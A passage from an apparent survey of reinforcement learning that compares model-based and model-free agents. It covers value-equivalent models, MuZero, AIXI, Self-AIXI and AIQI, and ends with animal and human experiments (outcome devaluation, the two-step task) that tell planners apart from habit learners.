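| Wrong model | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The wrong model always predicts the wrong fault, but with γ = 0.8, both models give a working machine a value of 3.48 and a stopped one 3.79. They are value equivalent for every function that assigns the same number to both faults. If 𝒱 also contains a function that gives 1 for a snapped belt and 0 otherwise, the operators give 0.92 and 0.6 for a working machine, so the models are no longer value equivalent.

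Adding policies or functions can only rule models out, because a model has to pass every test in the larger set. If the sets contain everything, only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues also show that in an environment with S states, A actions and known rewards, m sufficiently different policies and k linearly independent functions leave at most S(SA − mk) free dimensions for the transition probabilities. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, ten policies are enough to cover all actions. Each new function then lowers the bound by 100,000, so 1,000 functions still leave up to 900 million dimensions out of about a billion. An agent whose value estimates are always weighted sums of a few features only needs a model that passes the tests for those features.

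This freedom is useful when the model is too simple to be right about everything. Suppose the agent can run the machine slowly or fast, but its model has to give "still working" and "seized bearing" the same probability. Grimm and colleagues compare the model that makes the observed transitions most likely with one fitted to the Bellman updates:

| Working, belt, bearing | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
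| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

Running the machine slowly is better because it is then more likely to keep working. An agent that plans with the maximum-likelihood model runs it fast, while an agent that plans with the other model runs it slowly, even though that model assigns zero probability to the only fault that slow running causes. In experiments on two small grid games and a pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence also led to better policies than conventional models did, especially when the models had little capacity.

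A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), drops the separate set of functions and requires only that a model give each policy in Π its true value function. Many models can meet this requirement even if Π contains every policy. The wrong fault model is one of them, since both faults have the same value under any policy. However, it can give wrong values when the rewards change. If repairing a bearing starts to cost 5, the true value of a working machine is still 3.48, because bearings never fail, but the wrong model gives −2.58. A successor representation would still give the correct value.

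### Where the classifications disagree

For 10,000 states and 10 actions, the definitions from earlier sections give these answers:

| Object | Numbers stored | By memory growth | What it estimates | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-table | 100,000 | model-free | values | no |
| Successor table with first actions | 1 billion | model-based | rewards and visits under one policy | new rewards, one round of improvement |
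| Successor features, 10 per pair | 1 million | model-free | feature totals under one policy | same, for rewards built from the features |
| Value-equivalent table of rank 10 | 2.1 million | model-free | rewards and some effects of transitions | yes, for the policies and functions covered |
| MuZero's networks | set by the designer | no clear answer | rewards, values and action probabilities | yes, by tree search |

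The "rank 10" model is of the type Grimm and colleagues used in their grid experiments. It stores each action's transition matrix as the product of a matrix with 10 columns and a matrix with 10 rows. If the rank stays fixed as the environment grows, the model's memory is o(S²A), so it is model-free under the 2006 definition, even though an agent can run value iteration on it. The successor table with first actions is as large as a full transition table, so it is not model-free under that definition, even though the agent learns it with a temporal-difference update and chooses actions without searching ahead.

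Neuroscientists usually place the successor representation between model-based and model-free agents. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) calls it a "precompiled" representation of the model under a given policy. That description fits the factory example, since the agent can adjust to new rewards with little computation but has to recompute the representation when the transitions or the policy change.

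### Is a value-equivalent model really a model?

MuZero's dynamics function accepts actions that the agent has not taken, predicts their rewards, and can run repeatedly on its own output. A planner needs a model that can do these things, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that any planning method for MDPs could use MuZero's dynamics function. In Go, they gave MuZero up to 10 seconds of search per move, although it had trained with only about 0.1 seconds. It played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero as more than a stronger DQN because it searches inside its learned model.

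The alternative view is that the dynamics function is a set of extra layers in a value function, since its output matters only through the rewards, values and action probabilities that the network computes from it. With small enough sets Π and 𝒱, a value-equivalent model can be a value function rewritten as a model. If Π contains only the policy "always run" and 𝒱 contains only its value function, the original factory is value equivalent to one in which the machine never changes condition and earns 2.89 a day when good, 1.33 when worn and 0 when broken. Those rewards are the values 14.44, 6.67 and 0 multiplied by 1 − γ. MuZero cannot learn this model, because its loss compares predicted rewards with real ones, but the example shows how weak a requirement value equivalence can be.

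In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents each on a pole-balancing task and a lunar-landing task, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards predicted by the learned models with those from the real environments. For the agent's own policy, predictions were accurate one or a few steps ahead, but the errors grew steadily with the number of steps. The models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data. For other action sequences, the errors were larger the less likely the agent was to choose them. In the pole-balancing and lunar-landing tasks, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate predictions for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

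He and colleagues then tested whether the models could support a search that started without guidance. They gave all actions equal prior probability and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The search worked to some extent for pole balancing but failed completely in the other two tasks. It did much better when it used the real environment's dynamics. Restoring MuZero's action probabilities also helped, partly because they kept the search near actions that the model predicted well. He and colleagues speculate that the model mainly gives MuZero a richer way to represent values and policies.

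The unguided search was a severe test because, in the lunar-landing task, it could run the model for 128 steps, although training had used only 10. But the Go result doesn't isolate the model's effect either, because that search kept the trained value network and action probabilities. The paper by He and colleagues also cites a study by Hamrick and colleagues in which search helped mostly during training. In most environments, the finished policy network did about as well without search.

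Together, these results support calling MuZero's dynamics function a model of what happens when the agent behaves roughly as it already does. They give much less reason to expect accurate predictions about very different behaviour, where a full model would be most useful.

### Agents that predict what they will see

Other learned models are trained to predict the observations themselves. SimPLe predicts Atari screens. The Dreamer agents compress each screen into a hidden state, as MuZero does, but also train that state to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues objected that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation in large problems, and that even compressed models of this type use most of their capacity on details that may not matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly describes a value-focused model as one that can predict observations incorrectly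 as long as it predicts values correctly.

Predicting observations gives a model many more targets to learn from. A single frame at MuZero's Atari resolution contains 27,648 colour values, while MuZero's loss uses one reward, one value and at most 18 action probabilities per step. He et al. suggest that the extra targets could help a model generalize when data are scarce, but they did not test this. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, takes an intermediate approach by training each predicted hidden state to match the encoding of the actual next observation.

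A model that predicts screens can also be useful for a new goal if the new reward depends on something visible that the model has learned to predict. MuZero's training doesn't require its model to keep details that never affected the old rewards. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, from the Atari work described earlier, both predict observations. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* trains new policies inside finished world models, which is similar to the unguided search at which MuZero's models mostly failed. The paper's title suggests that predicting the screen doesn't guarantee a good model either.

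## AIXI, Self-AIXI and AIQI, agents for arbitrary environments

The agents in earlier sections received the state of their environment, or at least an image or a list of features describing it. In general reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't receive a state. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The next percept can depend on the whole history of actions and percepts. Suppose the factory agent can only hear whether its machine rattles. The number of days since the last repair may matter more than today's rattle, so the agent has to consider its history.

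Aslanides, Leike and Hutter note in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that many state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms assume an ergodic MDP. In an ergodic MDP the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. General reinforcement learning makes as few assumptions as possible about the environment, so a single action can permanently prevent the agent from getting high reward.

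An environment ν gives the probability of each percept after a history and an action, and a policy gives the probability of each action after a history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a factor of 1 − γ keeps returns in the same range:

Rₜ = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

A history never repeats, because it gets longer at every step. With two actions and four possible percepts, there are about 1.07 billion ten-day histories. If each history counts as a state, S is infinite, so every program is model-free under the memory definition. Every program is also model-free under the G-profile if G contains every computable function.

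Researchers therefore classify agents by what they infer. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes model-based agents as ones that "explicitly infer and make use of a model of the environment". It introduces AIQI and states that every earlier established optimal agent for this setting was model-based.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts with a countable class of possible environments and gives each one a prior weight w(ν). Together they form a mixture environment ξ:

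ξ(percepts | actions) = Σᵥ w(ν) ν(percepts | actions)

Suppose two candidates have equal weight. The machine rattles on 10% of days in the first and 40% in the second. The mixture predicts a rattle with probability 25%. If the machine rattles, Bayes' rule raises the second candidate's weight to 80%, and the predicted probability of a rattle the next day becomes 34%.

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected return in ξ, assuming its later actions are also the best ones in ξ. To find this action by brute force, it would have to search every possible future up to some horizon. In the example with four percepts, looking ten days ahead means considering 1.07 billion futures.

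The usual class contains all computable environments. Each environment ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. No computer can calculate AIXI exactly for this class, so researchers use smaller classes and approximate searches.

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, so no other policy has a higher expected return under its prior. It can still do badly in the true environment. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, reports that AIXI explores too little to be asymptotically optimal and can perform poorly with certain priors.

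For example, suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.5 a day and has never pressed a certain button. Its prior assigns 99% probability to environments in which pressing the button cuts the daily reward to 0 forever, and 1% to environments in which pressing it raises the daily reward to 1 forever. The expected reward from pressing the button is 0.01 a day, less than 0.5, so AIXI never presses it. Its beliefs about the button never change, because all these environments look the same until AIXI presses it. If the button would in fact raise the reward, AIXI will forever receive half the reward it could have had.

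Researchers have proposed several variants that explore more. One uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to the current weights and then follows the best policy for that environment for a while. This agent still needs a model of the environment.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces AIXI's search with a prediction of the agent's own behaviour. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture ζ over policies. It updates the weights in ζ from its own actions, just as it updates those in ξ from percepts.

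Self-AIXI calculates the expected return of each possible action, assuming that the environment then behaves like ξ and the agent itself behaves like ζ. It maximizes only over the current action, taking the one with the highest expected return. Because this action is at least as good as ζ's average choice, ζ learns from slightly improved behaviour, and the improvements can accumulate. Catt and colleagues compare this with MuZero, which trains its action probabilities to predict the results of its own search.

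Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under an assumption they call "sensible off-policy". This assumption limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy after actions it would not normally take. The average shortfall after the worst such action must be less than 1/γ times the average shortfall after the agent's own actions, or 1.25 times if γ = 0.8. They conjectured that the assumption holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic cases.

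*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) disproves the assumption with a counterexample. The lengths K(ν) depend on the programming language, and a badly chosen language can give the agent a fixed, pessimistic belief about its own future behaviour. A simple game shows how such a belief can trap it. Each round has two steps, and the reward comes at the end:

| First action | Second action | Reward |
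|---|---|---|
| left | either | 0.5 |
| right | left | 0 |
| right | right | 1 |

Suppose Self-AIXI knows these rules, but ζ gives it only a 10% chance of choosing right at the second step. Going right first then has an expected reward of 0.1, so it goes left every time. It would go right and take the reward of 1 if it reached the second step, but it never does, so it gets no evidence to correct ζ. AIXI assumes it will act optimally later, so it goes right twice. Searching two steps ahead would also solve this game, but the counterexample extends to agents that search any fixed number of steps ahead.

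Kim and Lee propose that Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. It would then sometimes go right at the first step, take the reward of 1, and learn that this is how it behaves. They prove, without using the disproved assumption, that this version gets within ε of the best possible value, where ε depends on how often the agent acts at random. The proof still requires the true environment to be in the class that ξ mixes over and the agent's own policy to be in the class that ζ mixes over.

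### How AIQI works

AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, has no mixture over environments. It uses Bayesian inference to predict its own returns instead.

Researchers had already tried to avoid environment models in this setting. Feature reinforcement learning looks for a function that maps histories to the states of a small MDP, where the agent can then plan or use a method such as Q-learning. Hutter proved in 2014 that a suitable function exists for every environment, but not that an agent can learn it. Optimal Direct Policy Search tries candidate policies one after another, which requires episodes of limited length.

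AIQI works like this:

1. It considers only the rewards of the next H steps and rounds the resulting return down to a multiple of 1/M. With γ = 0.8, H = 3 and M = 10, the rewards 1, 0, 1 give a return of 0.2 × (1 + 0 + 0.64) = 0.328, which AIQI records as 0.3.
2. It inserts past returns into the history, each one directly after the action it belongs to.
3. For each possible action, a Bayesian mixture predicts the probability of every rounded return. The average of these returns, weighted by probability, is the estimated Q-value.
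4. With probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks one of the actions at random.

Inserting the returns is complicated because they arrive late. When the agent chooses its action on day 10, it knows the rewards up to day 9. With H = 3, the return of day 7 covers days 7, 8 and 9, so it is complete. The return of day 8 also includes the reward of day 10, and the return of day 9 includes those of days 10 and 11. If a sequence predictor required a return after every action, the two most recent returns would be missing.

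AIQI solves this by inserting a return only every N steps, where N is at least H. With N = 3, the predictor for day 10 uses a history that contains the returns of days 1, 4 and 7. Another predictor handles day 11, with the returns of days 2, 5 and 8, and a third handles day 12. AIQI uses the first predictor again on day 13, when the return of day 10 is also complete. AIQI therefore needs N separate mixtures.

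Each mixture consists of return-predictors, which are functions that give probabilities for the next return after a history and an action. They don't have to output percepts. Suppose two return-predictors start with equal weight, and the next return is 0.3. If one had given that return a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.2, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

The random actions keep the predictions accurate for all actions, not only the one the agent estimates to be best. Kim and Lee describe AIQI as a form of Monte Carlo control because it learns from complete H-step returns and keeps improving the policy that produced them. AIQI predicts the whole distribution of returns, whereas the Monte Carlo estimate of V(A) in the section on replay gives only their average.

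### The grain of truth

A Bayesian agent can only be sure of learning the truth if its prior gives the truth positive weight. For AIQI, this means that its initial class of return-predictors has to contain the distribution of returns that AIQI itself will produce. This is difficult to arrange because those returns depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictions, which depend on the class.

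Even if AIQI's class includes every computable return-predictor, it may not include the distribution of the returns that AIQI's policy produces. No program can compute the mixture of all these predictors, so the policy isn't computable either.

Economists know this as the grain of truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993 for players who try to predict each other in a repeated game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) list several later impossibility results and give a general solution based on reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015.

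A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. This could lead to a contradiction. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 0 or 1, then output the opposite of the answer, so any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering at random, giving each answer half the time. The program then outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so neither answer is wrong.

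For AIQI, the class can contain every return-predictor that a program with access to such an oracle can estimate to any desired precision. If the environment can be estimated in this way, and AIQI can break ties at random, then AIQI's policy and the distribution of its returns can be estimated in this way too. An ordinary program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is.

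Self-AIXI has the same problem, because its own policy has to be in the class of policies that ζ mixes over. Catt and colleagues assume that it is and leave the choice of a suitable class to future work. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent.

### What the theorems guarantee

A policy is strong asymptotically ε-optimal if, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value from the same history, or exceeds that gap only by amounts that shrink to zero. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI has this property in every environment of a class if its predictors have a grain of truth for all of them and

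- the exploration rate τ is at most ε(1 − γ)/10,
- M is at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)),
- H is large enough that the ignored rewards can add at most ε(1 − γ)/10 to the return, and
- N is at least H + log(ε/5)/log γ.

For γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the exploration rate can be at most 0.002, and M must be at least 500. H must be at least 28 and N at least 46, so AIQI needs at least 46 mixtures, each of which is updated with a new return at most once every 46 steps.

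The proof relies on a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which implies that a Bayesian mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities if the mixture gives the true distribution positive weight. AIQI's estimates of its own policy's Q-values therefore become accurate, apart from errors caused by rounding and by ignoring rewards after H steps. The action with the highest estimate is then close to the best one, assuming that AIQI follows its usual policy afterwards.

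To get from there to the best overall policy, Kim and Lee use an idea similar to policy iteration, which stops when no single change of action improves the policy. They follow a hypothetical agent for N − H + 1 steps, 19 in the example. At each step, this agent takes the action whose best possible Q-value is furthest above its Q-value under AIQI's policy. Kim and Lee then add up how much AIQI could gain at each step by changing only its action at that step. N has to be larger than H because the returns inserted into the history must already be complete for each of these hypothetical steps.

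The total loss has five parts, each at most ε/5, or 0.02. They come from rounding, the ignored rewards, exploration, everything after the 19 steps, and the remaining error in the predictions.

The theorem gives no bound on how long AIQI takes to act well, unlike the results for Delayed Q-learning, which bound the number of mistakes. AIQI might visit the hypothetical histories only through random actions, and with two actions, each random choice may have a probability of only 0.001. To cover 19 such choices in a row, the proof requires the distance between the predicted and true distributions to fall below about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁸. This threshold is a limitation of the proof, and AIQI may act well much sooner.

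Randomness matters for the result as well as its proof. Kim and Lee note that Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that, in a sufficiently broad class of environments, AIXI and other deterministic policies are not strong asymptotically ε-optimal for ε below ¼. In the button example, AIQI will eventually press the button at random and discover the higher reward.

But AIQI will also press the button if doing so cuts the reward to 0 forever. The theorem still holds, because it compares AIQI with the best policy *from the same history*, and no policy can get any reward after the button is pressed. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents with this kind of optimality are certain to die eventually. They therefore consider the criterion too strong and prefer to compare agents with AIXI.

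Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI is asymptotically ε-Bayes-optimal. Its expected return in the mixture environment ξ eventually comes within ε of AIXI's, although AIQI never computes ξ. Because ξ is a weighted average of environments, an agent that is nearly optimal in each environment that still has substantial weight is also nearly optimal in ξ. Unlike AIXI, which is Bayes-optimal from the first step, AIQI may take arbitrarily long to get close.

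The results extend to several agents that learn together. If each AIQI agent has a grain of truth about the environment the others create, the agents converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

### Learning from another policy's history

So far, AIQI has learned from its own actions. Suppose instead that another policy, called the historic policy, produced the history before AIQI takes over. A policy is self-optimizing if its value after taking over approaches the best possible value as the history gets longer. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing for a given class of environments and historic policy, AIXI is too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to be self-optimizing in such cases.

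The two-step game shows why. The historic policy chooses left and right equally often at the first step. After going right, it chooses left 90% of the time and gets nothing. With γ = 0.5 and H = 2, a reward r at the end of a round gives a return of 0.5 × 0.5 × r = 0.25r, measured from the start of the round. Going left has always led to a return of 0.125. Going right has led to 0.25 10% of the time and to 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.025.

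After many such rounds, AIQI's predictions match these figures, except that with M = 100 it rounds 0.125 down to 0.12. It therefore goes left unless it acts at random. The best policy has a value of 0.33 at the start of a round, while always going left has a value of 0.17.

If AIQI stayed in control, its random actions would sometimes take it to the second choice, where it would pick the reward of 1, and its estimates could then recover. But a long record of the historic policy outweighs a few new rounds, and with γ = 0.5 the value depends mostly on the next few steps.

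AIXI can use the same record to learn the rules of the game. It learns that choosing right twice in a row gives a reward of 1, no matter how rarely the historic policy did this. AIXI's task is even easier in Kim and Lee's proof, because the class contains only the true environment. Their construction works for every horizon H ≥ 2. For H = 2, it shows that AIQI can fail for any tolerance ε below 0.25.

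It would be easy to conclude that AIQI fails because it has no model. Kim and Lee attribute the failure to on-policy learning, and two other agents support their explanation, though the paper does not test either of them on this example. Self-AIXI would learn the rules of the game, but it would also learn from the recorded actions that "it" usually goes left at the second choice. Q-learning has no model, but its update uses the best next action instead of the one the historic policy took. If it can distinguish the start of a round from the two possible second steps, it learns to go right. These are the values each agent would reach for the current round:

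| Agent | Has a model? | Left | Right | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | yes | 0.125 | 0.25 | right |
| Self-AIXI | yes | 0.125 | 0.025 | left |
| AIQI | no | 0.12 | 0.025 | left |
| Q-learning | no | 0.125 | 0.25 | right |

A model is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for success in this game. The agents that succeed assume that they will choose well at the second step, whereas the others expect to repeat what the record shows. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing under the extra condition that ζ performs almost as well in ξ as the good policies do, but the historic policy in this game violates that condition.

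Kim and Lee list temporal-difference learning as future work and connect it to this property. Q-learning is a temporal-difference method, but its usual guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, which is impossible when the states are histories, because histories never repeat.

### Experiments with a computable version

To test AIQI on a computer, Kim and Lee replaced the mixture of all return-predictors with context tree weighting (CTW). CTW predicts the next bit of a sequence from the most recent bits by averaging over many models that use different numbers of those bits, up to a fixed maximum. Its computation time per bit grows only in proportion to that maximum.

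The resulting agent, AIQI-CTW, was compared with MC-AIXI-CTW from *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). MC-AIXI-CTW uses CTW to predict percepts and a randomized tree search to plan. In AIQI-CTW, the CTW models learn only from the bits that encode returns.

Kim and Lee used three small games. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock again after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards. In the third game, the agent has to find a goal on a 4 × 4 grid.

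| | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon H | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Levels of return M | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Simulations per move (MC-AIXI-CTW) | 200 | 200 | 40 |

In eight runs of each game, AIQI-CTW performed better than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time because it does not search before each move. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. They shortened its runs and, on the grid, reduced the number of simulations to keep the running time manageable.

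These results compare the agents' computing time, not how much experience each one needs. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000. The theorem also does not cover the tested agent, which used N equal to H. The paper treats the longer period as a requirement of the proof only.

Catt and colleagues ran a similar comparison, in which an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

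### Which of these agents have a model

Kim and Lee class Self-AIXI as model-based, even though it does not search for a plan, because it learns the mixture ξ and uses it to calculate Q-values. The classification is less obvious under Sutton and Barto's distinction between planning and learning. Catt and colleagues present Self-AIXI as an agent that learns instead of planning, and their comparison table lists it as having an environment model but no planning. The table lists AIXI as having both and DQN as having neither.

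The two papers disagree about Compress and Control, an algorithm that Veness and colleagues published in 2015. Like AIQI, it predicts the distribution of returns and learns from the policy it is following. Catt and colleagues list it as having no environment model. Kim and Lee write that it evaluates policies with "a model-based approach", unlike AIQI.

The disagreement is probably about what counts as a model. Compress and Control learns how probable each state is for a given action and return, and uses Bayes' rule to turn this into the probability of each return in a given state. It therefore models states, but not how one state leads to the next. This is not a model of the environment under the usual textbook definition, which requires transition probabilities and rewards. The question doesn't arise for AIQI, because it predicts returns directly.

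### Could a return-predictor contain a simulation?

AIQI's algorithm has no step that infers an environment, but its return-predictors can be any functions in a very large class. One way to predict a return is to simulate the environment and the agent's policy for H steps many times and count how often each return occurs. Kim and Lee's argument for the grain of truth implies that their class contains a predictor equivalent to this simulation, because they combine the environment with AIQI's policy to show that the true distribution of returns is in the class.

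Neither Kim and Lee nor Catt and colleagues ask whether AIQI might come to depend on such a simulation, so the rest of this argument goes beyond their papers. Bayes' rule doesn't change the relative weights of two predictors that always give the same probabilities. In the two-step game, a predictor that stores the average results of going left and right can do as well as one that stores the rules and plays them out, so which one has more weight depends on the prior.

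If the prior favours short programs, a program that stores the results may get the most weight in a game this simple. In chess, a table of returns for every position would be enormous, while the rules fit on a page. A program that simulates the game could therefore be much shorter than any other accurate predictor and get most of the weight. AIQI would then be using a model of chess in practice, even though its algorithm doesn't specify one.

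A remark about Self-AIXI makes this more plausible. Catt and colleagues note that if ζ covers all computable policies, it is powerful enough to represent the evaluation and improvement of policies within itself. (A separate theorem, covered in a later section, says that sufficiently general agents must contain a model.)

Even so, AIQI could not use a hidden simulation the way AIXI uses ξ, because a return-predictor outputs only probabilities of returns. AIQI cannot get from it the next percept or the result of a different plan. In the game with the historic policy, even a predictor that simulated the rules perfectly would also have to simulate the historic policy, since that policy produced the returns. It would still predict 0.025 for going right, and AIQI would still go left.

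The simulation could also be wrong in ways that AIQI would never correct, because the weights depend only on how well each predictor forecasts returns. If a snapped belt and a seized bearing cost the same to repair, a simulation that always confuses them can keep its full weight, just as the wrong fault model in the previous section was value equivalent to the right one.

By Kim and Lee's wording, AIQI is model-free in any case, because it does not *explicitly* infer an environment. This does not tell us what the predictors with the most weight compute. That question is simpler for AIQI-CTW, because its context trees store only statistics about which return bits followed which recent bits and cannot run an environment forward.

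## Telling the two types apart by behaviour

Most of the definitions so far depend on knowing what the agent's algorithm stores, can access or infers. Psychologists and neuroscientists don't know this about a rat or a person, so they change something about a task and observe whether the subject's choices change immediately or only after new experience. The factory planner and the Q-learner in the first section differed in this way when the cost of a repair rose.

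This approach is older than reinforcement learning. Drummond and Niv (2024) contrast two accounts of why a rat presses a lever for food. Edward Thorndike thought rewards strengthen the link between a situation and an action, while Edward Tolman thought the rat learns which outcome the action produces. If Tolman is right, the rat should press less once it no longer wants the food or pressing no longer produces it, whereas on Thorndike's account it should keep pressing out of habit.

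### Devaluing the reward

In an outcome devaluation experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, where it finds a pellet. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. Finally, the experimenter tests whether the rat still presses the lever, without delivering any pellets. If pellets arrived, even a model-free learner could learn from experience that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and so press less.

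Psychologists call the behaviour goal-directed if the rat presses less after devaluation, and habitual if it does not. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan attributed the two results to two controllers in the brain. The model-based controller searches through the possible consequences of each action, while the model-free controller stores a "cached" value for each action, like a Q-value. The cached value of pressing the lever is a single number with no record of which food the rat received, so it stays the same when the food loses its appeal.

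They had to explain these findings:

| Response and training | Does devaluation reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Lever press, moderate training | yes |
| Lever press, extensive training | no |
| Two actions for two different foods, extensive training | yes |
| Entering the magazine, extensive training | yes, on weaker evidence |
| Lever press, extensive training, damage to dopamine input of the dorsolateral striatum | yes |
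| Lever press, moderate training, damage to the prelimbic cortex | no |

The dorsolateral striatum lies deep in the brain, and the prelimbic cortex is part of the rat's prefrontal cortex. After damage to either region, the controller that depends on the other region seems to guide behaviour.

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that each controller estimates how uncertain its values are, and that the brain uses whichever value is more certain. Early in training, the planner's values are more certain because a single observation can change them for every state. However, each step of search adds computational error. The cached values take longer to learn but need no search, so after extensive training they are more certain for the lever press, which is two steps from the food. Entering the magazine is only one step from the food, so the planner keeps control of that action.

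With two actions and two foods, the rat's experience is spread over more states and actions. Both controllers also give old data less weight because the task may change. The resulting shortage of recent data affects the cache more than the planner, so the planner stays in control. Simulations of the model reproduced this pattern, although Daw, Niv and Dayan did not try to match the rats' exact rates of pressing.

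### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment changes the value of a reward once, but Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task for people in which the values change continually (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). On each trial the subject first chooses between two symbols, here called left and right. Left leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and a green one 30%, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers two further options, which pay money with probabilities that drift slowly between 25% and 75%. The subjects knew that each symbol led mainly to one screen and that this would not change, but they had to learn which one.

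Suppose a subject chooses left, reaches the green screen by a rare transition and wins. A simple model-free learner credits the win to left and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner raises its estimate of the green screen's value. Since right leads to that screen more often, the planner becomes more likely to switch to right.

To keep the calculation short, let each screen have only one option, start every value at 0.5 and use a learning rate of 0.5. A win on the green screen raises its value to 0.75. For the planner, left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. These are the values after each possible trial on which the subject chose left:

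| Transition and result | Model-free: left, right | Planner: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| common, win | 0.75, 0.5 (stay) | 0.675, 0.575 (stay) |
| common, no win | 0.25, 0.5 (switch) | 0.325, 0.425 (switch) |
| rare, win | 0.75, 0.5 (stay) | 0.575, 0.675 (switch) |
| rare, no win | 0.25, 0.5 (switch) | 0.425, 0.325 (stay) |

The model-free learner's next choice depends only on whether it won. For the planner, a rare transition reverses the effect of winning or losing. Researchers treat this statistical interaction between reward and transition as the sign of planning.

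Seventeen people completed 201 trials each. As a group, they showed both patterns. They repeated a choice more often after a win, and this effect was smaller after a rare transition. The effect of winning was clearly positive in 14 people, its interaction with transition type in 10, and both in seven.

Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid agent that computes both sets of values and chooses by a weighted average:

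Q = w Q(planner) + (1 − w) Q(model-free)

The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the subjects fell between 0.29 and 0.59. In the example, a w of 0.39 puts left ahead of right by 0.19 after a win with a common transition, but by only 0.11 after a win with a rare one. The model-free part has another parameter, λ, which sets how much the final payment, as opposed to the current value of the screen reached, affects the learned value of the first choice. Its median was 0.57, so both seem to have mattered. The hybrid fitted the choices better than either type of agent alone. In an analysis that let the best model differ between people, the hybrid described an estimated 48% of the population, and the purely model-free learner described 18%.

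The subjects made their choices in a brain scanner. Daw and colleagues expected activity in the ventral striatum to follow the model-free prediction error, the difference between a model-free learner's prediction and the outcome. The activity also reflected model-based predictions, more strongly in people with a higher w. One explanation they considered is that a planner in the brain helps to train the model-free values, much as the model in Dyna does.

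The two-stage decision task is widely considered a "gold standard" for measuring model-based and model-free influences on human choice, according to *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* (Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, 2019).

### Model-free agents that look like planners

The original task gives subjects little reason to plan. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated it in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* and found that the best planner won on 55.7% of trials and the best simple model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. This is a particular problem in animal experiments, because animals tend to use simple strategies when complicated ones don't earn more reward.

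Akam and colleagues therefore studied a version with clearer differences. Common transitions have a probability of 80%, and each screen has one option. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner wins 64.9% of the time and the simple model-free learner 59.4%. However, the model-free learner now shows the interaction that is supposed to indicate planning, even though it ignores transitions.

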